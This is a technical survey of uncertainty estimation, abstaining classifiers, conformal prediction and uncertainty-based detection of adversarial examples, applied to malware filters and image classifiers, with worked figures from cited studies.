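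In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods, 12 of which allow the decomposition into expected entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between these two estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods and as high as 0.99 for some, so an image that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

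Mucsányi and colleagues got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing two unrelated estimators, the output of an ordinary network and a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the training data in the network's internal feature space. The detector was the best estimator at recognising corrupted images. However, its training had included corruptions of the same kind and severity as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the severity rose by one level, a change an attacker would be free to make.

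*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as the criterion, because true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be correlated, in which case good estimates would be too. They require that each estimate follow its own true value and not change when the other one does. Their results also depend heavily on the training method. The correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric quantities was 0.985 in a model that started from pretrained weights and 0.312 in one trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, so pretraining may explain some of what they found. Network size may also matter. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks grow, leaving the total almost entirely aleatoric.

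A model designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty can do better. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement among human annotators and was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. This result held only on datasets that record such disagreement, so a malware filter built this way would need several independent verdicts on each training file. Success is also hard to measure, because real datasets seldom include true values for either kind of uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues therefore built 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they can calculate those values, though they concede that no definition of the two kinds is universally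 accepted.

Some researchers defend the division. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite Sale and colleagues, who blame its problems on the limits of current mathematics. Their own reply to Bickford Smith and colleagues is that the competing measures follow from different choices of loss and so do not contradict each other. They start from the loss of the true probabilities $p$ when the outcomes come from the model's predictions $q_\theta$, averaged over the ensemble members $\theta$. With log loss and an average prediction $\bar q$, it splits into three:

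$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[-\sum_y q_\theta(y)\ln p(y)\Big]=\underbrace{K(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The last two terms are the mutual information and the expected entropy. The bias term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth.

The copied malware shows why the extra term, bias, matters. Before retraining, every member of the ensemble gives the 199 files a 1% probability of malware, when the true figure is about 50%. The aleatoric term is 0.056 nats and the epistemic term is zero, so both measures show almost no uncertainty. An operator cannot compute the bias of 0.642 nats from the model's outputs and has to get labels for some of those files, which the filter has just let through as safe.

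## Theory: guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

A filter can be useful without explaining its uncertainty if it makes few mistakes on the files it classifies and sends few ordinary files to the analyst. Researchers have proved several guarantees of this form, which differ in what the attacker can do. Most assume that files with the same features always have the same label.

### Detecting an attack and classifying it

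Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, the option to reject inputs at most doubles the perturbation budget a defender can withstand. This is a smaller gain than one might expect, since noticing that an input is suspicious seems easier than classifying it correctly.

Here, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within $\varepsilon$. Rejecting the unaltered $x$ counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could be robust by rejecting everything.

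Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. It handles a possibly altered input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

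Suppose $\hat x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original $x$. Every input the search considers then lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the detector either rejects or gives the correct label. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

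The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so the classifier has no direct practical use. Tramèr uses it to check published claims. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector already used, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust through extra computation alone. A claim of robust detection at distance $\varepsilon$ is therefore about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$, which can be compared with well-established results.

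One detector for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a claimed accuracy of 75% against attacks at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. The best known classifier reached 30% at half that distance, 1.45. Where papers report separate error rates, Tramèr adds them up. Another CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of ordinary images, raised false alarms on 20% of them and missed 19% of attacks. These rates total 44%, which implies an accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% at half the distance. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any known one. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

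The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector for distance $\varepsilon$ if it rejects any input that has a differently classified input within $\varepsilon/2$. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had an accuracy of 39% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, and a certified detector had an accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

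The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. For programs, this could be the number of reversible edits, although Tramèr's comparison figures are all for images. The definition of robustness also does not account for task noise. If half the files with some feature vector are malicious, the definition counts a detector as wrong on half of them if it labels them and on all of them if it rejects them.

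### Rejecting inputs from a batch

Limits on how far an attacker can move an input from the original suit programs less well than images. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this limit. The attacker knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm, and may replace any number of test inputs with arbitrary ones. But the algorithm receives the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it rejects any.

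The guarantees bound the error rate and the rejection rate. The error rate is the share of the batch that the filter accepts and misclassifies. The rejection rate is the share of the original batch, before the attacker changed it, that the filter would reject. No useful algorithm could guarantee a low rejection rate on the actual test inputs, because the attacker may have replaced all of them.

The algorithm, Rejectron, chooses from a fixed class of classifiers, which must include the true labelling rule:

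1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that also fits all the training labels but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. Otherwise the true rule, which also fits the training labels, would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron rejects few clean test inputs, because the classifiers it compares agree on every training input, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

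The strength of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for a cut-off on a single feature and $p+1$ for linear classifiers on $p$ features. With $n$ training and $n$ test inputs, both rates are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

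For a linear filter on EMBER's 2,381 features, with 1.55 million files each for training and testing, this comes to about 26% for each rate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for every class. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error falls much faster, roughly as $d/n$.

The algorithm needs the batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, and only their number is suspicious. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image for each of eight letters, slightly changing a single pixel in every copy. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from training data alone, failed on these copies. A simple variant of their own method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish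 training inputs from test inputs, had low error and rejection rates.

A filter that must allow or block each file on arrival cannot examine files in a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a batch check daily on images a detector has already classified, and an operator could do the same with files. The check might also flag a popular, harmless new program if thousands of copies arrive at once and the training files do not determine its label.

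### One input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time rather than in a batch. In each of $T$ rounds, the attacker either injects an input or lets through a clean one drawn at random, with no limit on the number of injections. The learner (the learning program) predicts a label or abstains, and then receives the true label. Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only when the input was clean.

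Suppose a file is malicious exactly when one feature exceeds an unknown cut-off. At any time there is a gap between the highest value known to be harmless and the lowest known to be malicious. If the learner had to predict every time, an attacker could keep choosing values inside the gap and force a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. A learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes. It also abstains on few clean inputs. Among $n$ clean inputs, only the two nearest the cut-off, one on each side, can fall in the gap left by the others. The chance that the newest input is one of them is at most $2/n$, so the expected number of clean abstentions over a million rounds is at most about 28.

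For richer classes, a learner that abstains whenever the remaining classifiers disagree may abstain too often, so a learner must sometimes risk a mistake. Goel and colleagues track the probability that the remaining classifiers could label $k$ fresh clean inputs in every possible combination. Given a new input, their algorithm calculates what this probability would become under each of the two labels. If both labels would leave at least 60% of its current value, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the higher probability, so each mistake reduces the probability by over 40%. The expected number of mistakes is at most $d^2\ln T$, with at most $6d$ abstentions on clean inputs.

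*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by combining all values of $k$ in one weighted sum. Its learner makes at most $d\ln(1+T)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes and, in expectation, at most two clean abstentions. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, the limit on mistakes falls from about 1,400 to 480, and the limit on clean abstentions from about 60 to 2.

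These limits require the learner to know the distribution of clean inputs, which the operator of a malware filter does not know. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee without this knowledge for every class of finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues have since found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors, which is about $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$ the designer chooses. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that the total of mistakes and clean abstentions must be of order $\sqrt T$ even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of a thousand errors, compared with 28 for the cut-off learner.

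The trade-off also assumes that the attacker fixes all injections in advance, but an attacker with access to the filter can adapt to its decisions. Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee against adaptive attackers for some classes of classifiers, including linear ones, but its bounds contain the factor $p^5$, where $p$ is the number of features. With EMBER's 2,381 features, this factor alone is about $8\times10^{16}$, far more than the number of files any filter will see.

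A malware filter also gets different feedback from the processor in Blanchard and colleagues' example, which guesses which way a program will branch and soon finds out whether it was right. The filter gets labels mainly for the files it refers. Some of the guarantees cover the opposite case, in which a learner sees labels only when it predicts. The cut-off learner would still work with a filter's feedback, since it learns only from inputs on which it abstains. The general algorithms also learn from their mistakes, so they would need labels for the files the filter allowed.

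None of these models penalizes abstentions on injected inputs, so an attacker can flood the analyst with reviews that the operator has to pay for, without affecting any of the guarantees.

### What label noise does to the guarantees

So far, the guarantees for batches and sequences assume that a fixed rule determines every label, including those of the attacker's inputs. This excludes task noise and the copied malware discussed earlier. Without noise, the learner can discard every classifier that contradicts even one label. An unexpected label may be due to chance when there is noise, so the learner has to keep more classifiers as candidates, and an attacker can choose inputs on which those classifiers disagree.

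The effect of label noise depends on its type. Goldwasser and colleagues first let each label be wrong with probability at most $\eta<1/2$, so the correct label is always the more likely one. Rejectron still works if it gets extra clean examples, and the number it needs grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$.

They then assume only that some classifier in the class is wrong on at most a share $\eta$ of both the training and the test distribution. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. With 1% label noise, this limit is about 3.5%.

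An invented example shows why the limit involves a square root. Ten kinds of packed file each make up 1% of clean files, and all are labelled "harmless" in the training data. If up to 1% of labels may be wrong, every label for one of the ten kinds could be wrong. An attacker fills the test batch with equal numbers of all ten kinds, one of which is malicious. A filter that accepts them all has an error rate of 10% on this batch, while a filter that rejects them all also rejects 10% of clean files. Rejecting five kinds at random gives an expected error rate of 5% and an expected rejection rate of 5% on clean files. More training data would not help, because it would contain the same wrong labels. Without noise, the filter could trust the labels and accept all ten kinds without error.

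The master's thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends Goel and colleagues' sequential model to noisy labels. The result covers only classifiers that apply a cut-off to one feature. It assumes that the distribution of clean inputs is known and that each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta<1/2$. Because noise makes some mistakes unavoidable, Heinzler counts only the mistakes in excess of those the true cut-off would make.

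The learner again abstains in the gap where the cut-off may lie, but it no longer narrows the gap after every label. It divides the gap into three parts that are equally likely to contain a clean input, and waits for

$$M=\frac{16\ln T}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

labels from the middle part. It then discards the cut-offs that fit these labels clearly worse than the best one does. An attacker may have injected some or all of the $M$ inputs, but wherever they lie in the middle part, their labels very probably rule out at least one of the outer parts, so the gap shrinks by a third or more.

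The expected number of extra mistakes is at most 1, whatever the noise rate. The cost of noise appears in the clean abstentions, for which Heinzler's formula gives these upper limits over a million rounds:

| Share of wrong labels, $\eta$ | Labels needed per step, $M$ | Limit on clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 221 | 19,400 |
| 10% | 345 | 28,100 |
| 25% | 884 | 59,700 |
| 40% | 5,526 | 230,000 |
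| 45% | 22,105 | 544,000 |

Even without noise, the limit is far above the earlier learner's 28, because this learner waits for $M$ labels at every step. As $\eta$ approaches one half, $M$ grows without bound. In the earlier example of copied malware, 99 of 199 identical-looking files had the less common label. If labels were that noisy everywhere, $M$ would be about 8.8 million, and the learner would go through a million rounds without narrowing the gap.

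Heinzler's attacker is also weaker than Goel and colleagues'. Heinzler's attacker may not inject inputs from regions where clean inputs never occur, which excludes entirely new kinds of program. The attacker also cannot seek out inputs with especially noisy labels, since the noise rate is the same everywhere.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses an already trained classifier to output a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage (different from a selective classifier's coverage). The guarantee holds under task noise because its proof does not assume that the input determines the label.

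The developer first chooses a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as $s(x,y)=1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the predicted probability of label $y$. The next step is to compute the score of the true label for each of $n$ labelled files that were not used in training. For coverage $1-\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the scores are in increasing order. With 1,000 calibration files and 90% coverage, $1001\times0.9=900.9$, so $q$ is the 901st smallest score. The set for a new file contains every label with a score of at most $q$.

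The proof assumes that the new file and the calibration files are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 files is equally likely. The score of the new file's true label is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The probability that it ranks among the lowest 901 is 901/1001, or 90.01%. Using the 900th score would give 89.91%, just short of the target.

Suppose $q$ is 0.60, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. The ransomware file at 55% benign and 45% malware gets both labels, and the filter defers it to the analyst. A file at 95% benign gets only the benign label. If the filter were right on more than about 90% of the calibration files, $q$ would be below 0.5 and no file could get both labels, though some might get neither. To get two-label sets, the operator would have to set the coverage target above the filter's accuracy.

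The 90% is also an average over all files. If one file in ten is malicious, a filter can reach 90% by covering every harmless file and no malware. Calibrating separately on harmless and malicious files prevents this.

Gradual change in malware, which detectors with conformal rejection have to handle, breaks exchangeability, and so does an attacker who chooses a file for its score. If the attacker alters the ransomware until the filter gives it a 95% probability of being benign, the score of the true label rises from 0.55 to 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the set contains only "benign". *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues (2022) with showing that standard conformal prediction loses its coverage under attacks of limited Euclidean size.

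Robust versions restore the guarantee by limiting how far an attack can move the score. If no allowed change can raise the true label's score by more than $b$, then

$$s(x,y)\le q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(x+\delta,y)\le q+b \qquad\text{for every allowed } \delta.$$

Raising the threshold to $q+b$ therefore keeps the true label in the set at least as often as before.

With $b=0.15$, the threshold in the example rises to 0.75. The ransomware's author can lower the probability of malware only from 45% to 30%, which is above the new minimum of 25%, so the label stays in the set. But every file with a malware probability between 25% and 75% now gets both labels, whether or not anyone has altered it. If 6% of ordinary files lie between 40% and 60%, and 15% lie between 25% and 75%, a filter that processes 10,000 ordinary files a month defers 1,500 of them instead of 600. Papers on robust conformal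 prediction usually report the average set size. With two classes and no empty sets, an average of 1.15 labels means that 15% of files go to the analyst.

Methods differ mainly in how they find the bound. Gendler and colleagues' method, RSCP, uses randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. The average changes slowly as the input changes, which gives a bound for any budget. In practice, a program can only estimate this average from a limited number of copies, so a valid guarantee must allow for sampling error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that RSCP's guarantee is flawed in practice and that its sets tend to be large. Their RSCP+ repairs the guarantee, and two further methods shrink the sets, one by transforming the scores after training and the other by changing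 the training.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead uses neural network verification to calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over all allowed input changes. It reports coverage above the target in every test and smaller prediction sets than earlier methods. Massena and colleagues (2025) used networks whose output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The bound on the output change is then that multiple times the largest allowed input change, which takes almost no computation.

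*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) aims for a better balance between ordinary and robust performance than RSCP. It sets its threshold from quantiles over both the data and the perturbations, so it protects against most perturbations rather than all, which is a weaker guarantee when an attacker can search for the exceptions. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists other methods that also cover poisoning.

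None of these coverage guarantees limits under-confidence attacks. A set with both labels contains the true one, so an attacker who makes harmless files look doubtful lengthens the analyst's queue while leaving coverage intact or raising it. The analyst also cannot tell from a two-label set why a file is in the queue. With a robust threshold, it may be there only because the threshold allows for attacks. The sequential learners have the same limitation. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, the learner gets no information about which inputs the attacker injected, so it cannot count its mistaken abstentions.

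## Experiments: using uncertainty to detect attacks

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether adversarial examples produce unusually high predictive uncertainty. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The hypothesis assumes that an attack that alters an image without changing what it depicts will probably move it out of that part, into a region where the training data do not determine the answer. Models that give the same answer on natural images should give different answers there. Nearly all the experiments use images, so their figures are only a rough guide to malware filters.

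### Early detectors

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built a detector that uses logistic regression to combine two numbers. The first is the variance of the network's predictions over 50 dropout passes. The second is a density estimate, which measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label.

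They trained convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and attacked only images that the network classified correctly. The detector had to distinguish the attacked images from the originals and from copies with a similar amount of random noise. Its AUROC, here the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. None of the attacks was adaptive, and they trained the detector's logistic regression on examples of the same attacks. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also used dropout uncertainty to distinguish attacked images from test images, but added that much more research was needed.

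Feinman and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 differ greatly between attacks:

| Attack | Images whose uncertainty rose | Images whose density fell | AUROC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Iterative, stopped when the label changed | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Iterative, continued past that point | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| Saliency map (changes selected pixels) | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
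| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The two iterative attacks repeat the fast gradient sign step and differ only in when they stop. Stopping early usually raised the uncertainty, while continuing lowered it for almost every image. The combined detector still recognised the images from the longer attack because their density was low. An operator who looked only at dropout variance would have considered those images safer than the originals.

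### Why uncertainty can rise or fall

Suppose a two-class model starts out fairly sure of the right label, and an attack steadily reduces the gap between the logits of the true class and the other class.

| Logit gap | Probability of the true class | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.191 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.688 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.191 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.003 |

The label changes when the gap passes zero, where entropy is highest. An attack that stops at −0.2 leaves the prediction much more uncertain than before. At −3 the label is wrong but the entropy is the same as at the start, and at −8 the model gives the wrong class a higher probability than it ever gave the right one. Disagreement between dropout passes often follows a similar pattern, with the passes split between the two classes near the boundary and all favouring the wrong one far beyond it.

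Attacks that search for the smallest possible change tend to produce high uncertainty because they stop once the label is wrong. Attacks with a fixed budget tend to use all of it, so they often continue past that point. If an image is ambiguous to begin with, its entropy has little room to rise, and almost any successful attack will lower it.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog". They attacked CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 10% under both attacks, and predictions were less uncertain than on the clean images, although neither attack was designed to lower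 uncertainty. They report the same trend on several other datasets. They give no detection rate for the unmodified model, but a filter that refers its most uncertain cases to humans would tend to refer fewer attacked images than clean ones.

The Carlini–Wagner attack thus lowered uncertainty in this experiment but raised it in the one by Feinman and colleagues. Where the attack stopped probably explains much of the difference. Feinman and colleagues used a version that changes as few pixels as possible, whereas Lu and colleagues used one with a fixed budget. The models and uncertainty scores also differed.

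*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty rose under attack. It tested a ResNet-50, a common image network, with 100 dropout passes on simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, neither adaptive. For one grenade image, the variance rose from 0.222 to 5.614 under the strongest projected gradient attack and to 0.555 under the strongest fast gradient attack.

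These figures come from a single image, and the study reports no detection rate. One correctly classified but noisy training image had a variance of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the fast gradient attacks would also have flagged that image. Lekhak and colleagues warn that variance may not rise under every attack.

They also seem to have computed the variance from the logits, because the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25 and theirs is 5.614. Logit variance can be large even when the prediction is nearly certain. If half the dropout passes give a logit gap of 4 and half give 12, the variance of the gap is 16, but the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.9994%, with a variance below 0.0001. An attack that pushes the logits far past the decision boundary may therefore raise the logit variance while lowering the entropy.

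### Aleatoric and epistemic scores as detectors

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), entropy and mutual information gave opposite results on the same attacked images. The task was to distinguish cats from dogs, using a pretrained ResNet with dropout before its last layer and 20 passes per image. The attacks had full access to the model but aimed only to change the label. As in Feinman and colleagues' test, the detector had to separate attacked images from both clean and noisy ones. With a perturbation budget of 5, the results were:

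| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient method | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means an attacked image had higher entropy than an ordinary one only 7% of the time. Mutual information did better on the two iterative attacks, though an AUROC of 0.73 is still weak for a detector. Entropy and mutual information were both near chance on the fast gradient method. Doubling the budget changed the figures little.

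Smith and Gal suggest that many ordinary cat and dog images were ambiguous to the model, which gave those images high entropy. Suppose every dropout pass gives an ordinary image probabilities of 70% and 30%. Its entropy is 0.611 nats and its mutual information is zero. After an attack, half the passes might give the wrong class a probability of 99% and the other half 75%. The entropy falls to 0.386 nats, while the mutual information rises to 0.077 nats because the passes now give different probabilities.

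A separate experiment on MNIST supports the explanation. Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging their pixels gives an overlay that resembles no real digit. Averaging their compressed representations in an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, gives a plausible digit that could be read as either of two numbers. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose clearly only for the overlays. An alarm based on entropy would therefore also go off for naturally ambiguous digits, whose uncertainty is task noise.

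Mutual information has its own weakness. Since it cannot exceed the total entropy, an attacker who pushes the entropy close to zero lowers both.

For the basic iterative method, a detector that flagged *low* entropy would have had an AUROC of 0.93, well above that of mutual information. But an attacker could evade it by stopping the iterations earlier, at an entropy typical of ordinary images. The detector would also send analysts the cases the classifier is surest about, which is the reverse of the usual review rule.

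Schweighofer and colleagues found a different ranking of uncertainty measures for unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on one dataset and tested whether they could use uncertainty to detect images from another, in 16 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Total and aleatoric measures generally beat epistemic ones, and an epistemic measure came first in only one pairing. When the unfamiliar images were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, epistemic measures did better than the others at intermediate levels of corruption and about equally well at the highest level.

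These images came from other datasets or standard corruptions, so the ranking may not apply to attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested attacked images, but only to understand the measures, and they don't claim robustness. They offer the low noise in their datasets as one explanation for the strong performance of aleatoric measures, which would fit Smith and Gal's result. High entropy is a good sign of unfamiliarity when few ordinary images are ambiguous, but it produces false alarms when many are. A malware filter that receives many packed files from both classes is closer to the second case.

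### Attackers who know about the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout variance on its own. The reimplementation, which used 30 dropout passes, caught 96% of MNIST images from the fast gradient sign and saliency map attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of images from the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack did not take the detector into account.

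They then designed an attack to fool both the classifier and the detector. Their first version added the uncertainty score to the quantity the attack minimises. It mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The detector computes its score from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weighting between the attack's goals worked throughout the search.

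In the second version, Carlini and Wagner sampled several dropout networks, each with a different set of units switched off, and searched for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. The search did not use the uncertainty score, but if enough sampled networks agree on a label, others will very probably agree too, and the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector made the attack harder. The average Euclidean size of the change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it began to approach what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

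Hiding the network's weights gave little further protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different subsets of the data and used the first to attack the second. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% when they allowed changes averaging 4.23.

The density estimate did no better. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the images from the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack had a higher density than the originals, so the attack evaded this detector although it was not designed to. On MNIST, an adaptive attack evaded it with an average change of 3.81.

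Randomness can also make a model look more secure than it is. *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (Däubener and Fischer, 2020) studies networks with random weights, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The direction an attack should follow varies from one random pass to the next, so an attack that relies on a single pass is inefficient and makes the model look robust. Däubener and Fischer therefore also used stronger attacks, which estimate the direction from 5 or 100 passes.

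Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a Gaussian process classifier. They used a set of spam emails, two pairs of digits from MNIST and two pairs of clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, and optimised the model on only 750 examples. Their attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x),$$

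where the confidence is in the wrong class. It succeeded on every example, although the confidence often ended at about 0.948, just short of the target. The second condition cost the attacker very little. Compared with an attack that only had to reach high confidence, the average change rose from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam and from 0.029 to 0.030 on the digits 3 and 8, and stayed at 0.053 on 1 and 9. An over-confidence attack pursues only low uncertainty and can leave the label as it was.

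The same examples often fooled a Bayesian neural network that the attack had not used. This network tended to be uncertain when it misclassified ordinary images or images from a Carlini–Wagner attack on another network, but it was often wrong with low uncertainty on Grosse and colleagues' examples. The spam result is closest to security practice, but the attack altered numerical features, and a spammer would still have to write a message with those features.

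A non-adaptive test measures how well a detector recognises the output of particular attacks on a particular dataset. The result is useful for estimating how well the detector will catch people who run published attack code unchanged. It sets no lower limit on the detection rate against someone who knows about the detector, as the failure of dropout variance shows. It can also mislead because an attack with a larger budget may be easier to detect if it moves an image to an unusual region.

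Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at low false-alarm rates, which matter when analysts have little time. Suppose one detector catches 80% of attacks without any false alarms but ranks the rest no better than chance. A second catches nothing until it has flagged 10% of ordinary inputs, and then catches everything. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of ordinary inputs, the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second none. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. They also ask researchers to use strong iterative attacks, to show that attackers who know about the detector cannot evade it, and to test on more than MNIST, where several defences looked much better than they did on CIFAR-10.

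### Testing inputs in batches

A defender can also test a batch of inputs together, as Rejectron does. Carlini and Wagner tested an early detector of this kind that used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two groups after a kernel transformation. It could not distinguish 100 attacked MNIST images from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and compare their spread instead of their average. The test has four steps:

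1. Compute the features of a reference set of clean images and of the new batch.
2. Measure how widely the features are spread within each group.
3. Add small random noise to the images and compare how the features of the two groups respond.
4. Combine the two differences and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the images between the two groups and records how large the difference becomes by chance. This fixes the false alarm rate on clean batches. Uncertainty does not have to rise under attack, because the test counts a difference in either direction. Zhou and colleagues expect some attacks to make image features more spread out than those of clean images, and others to make them less spread out.

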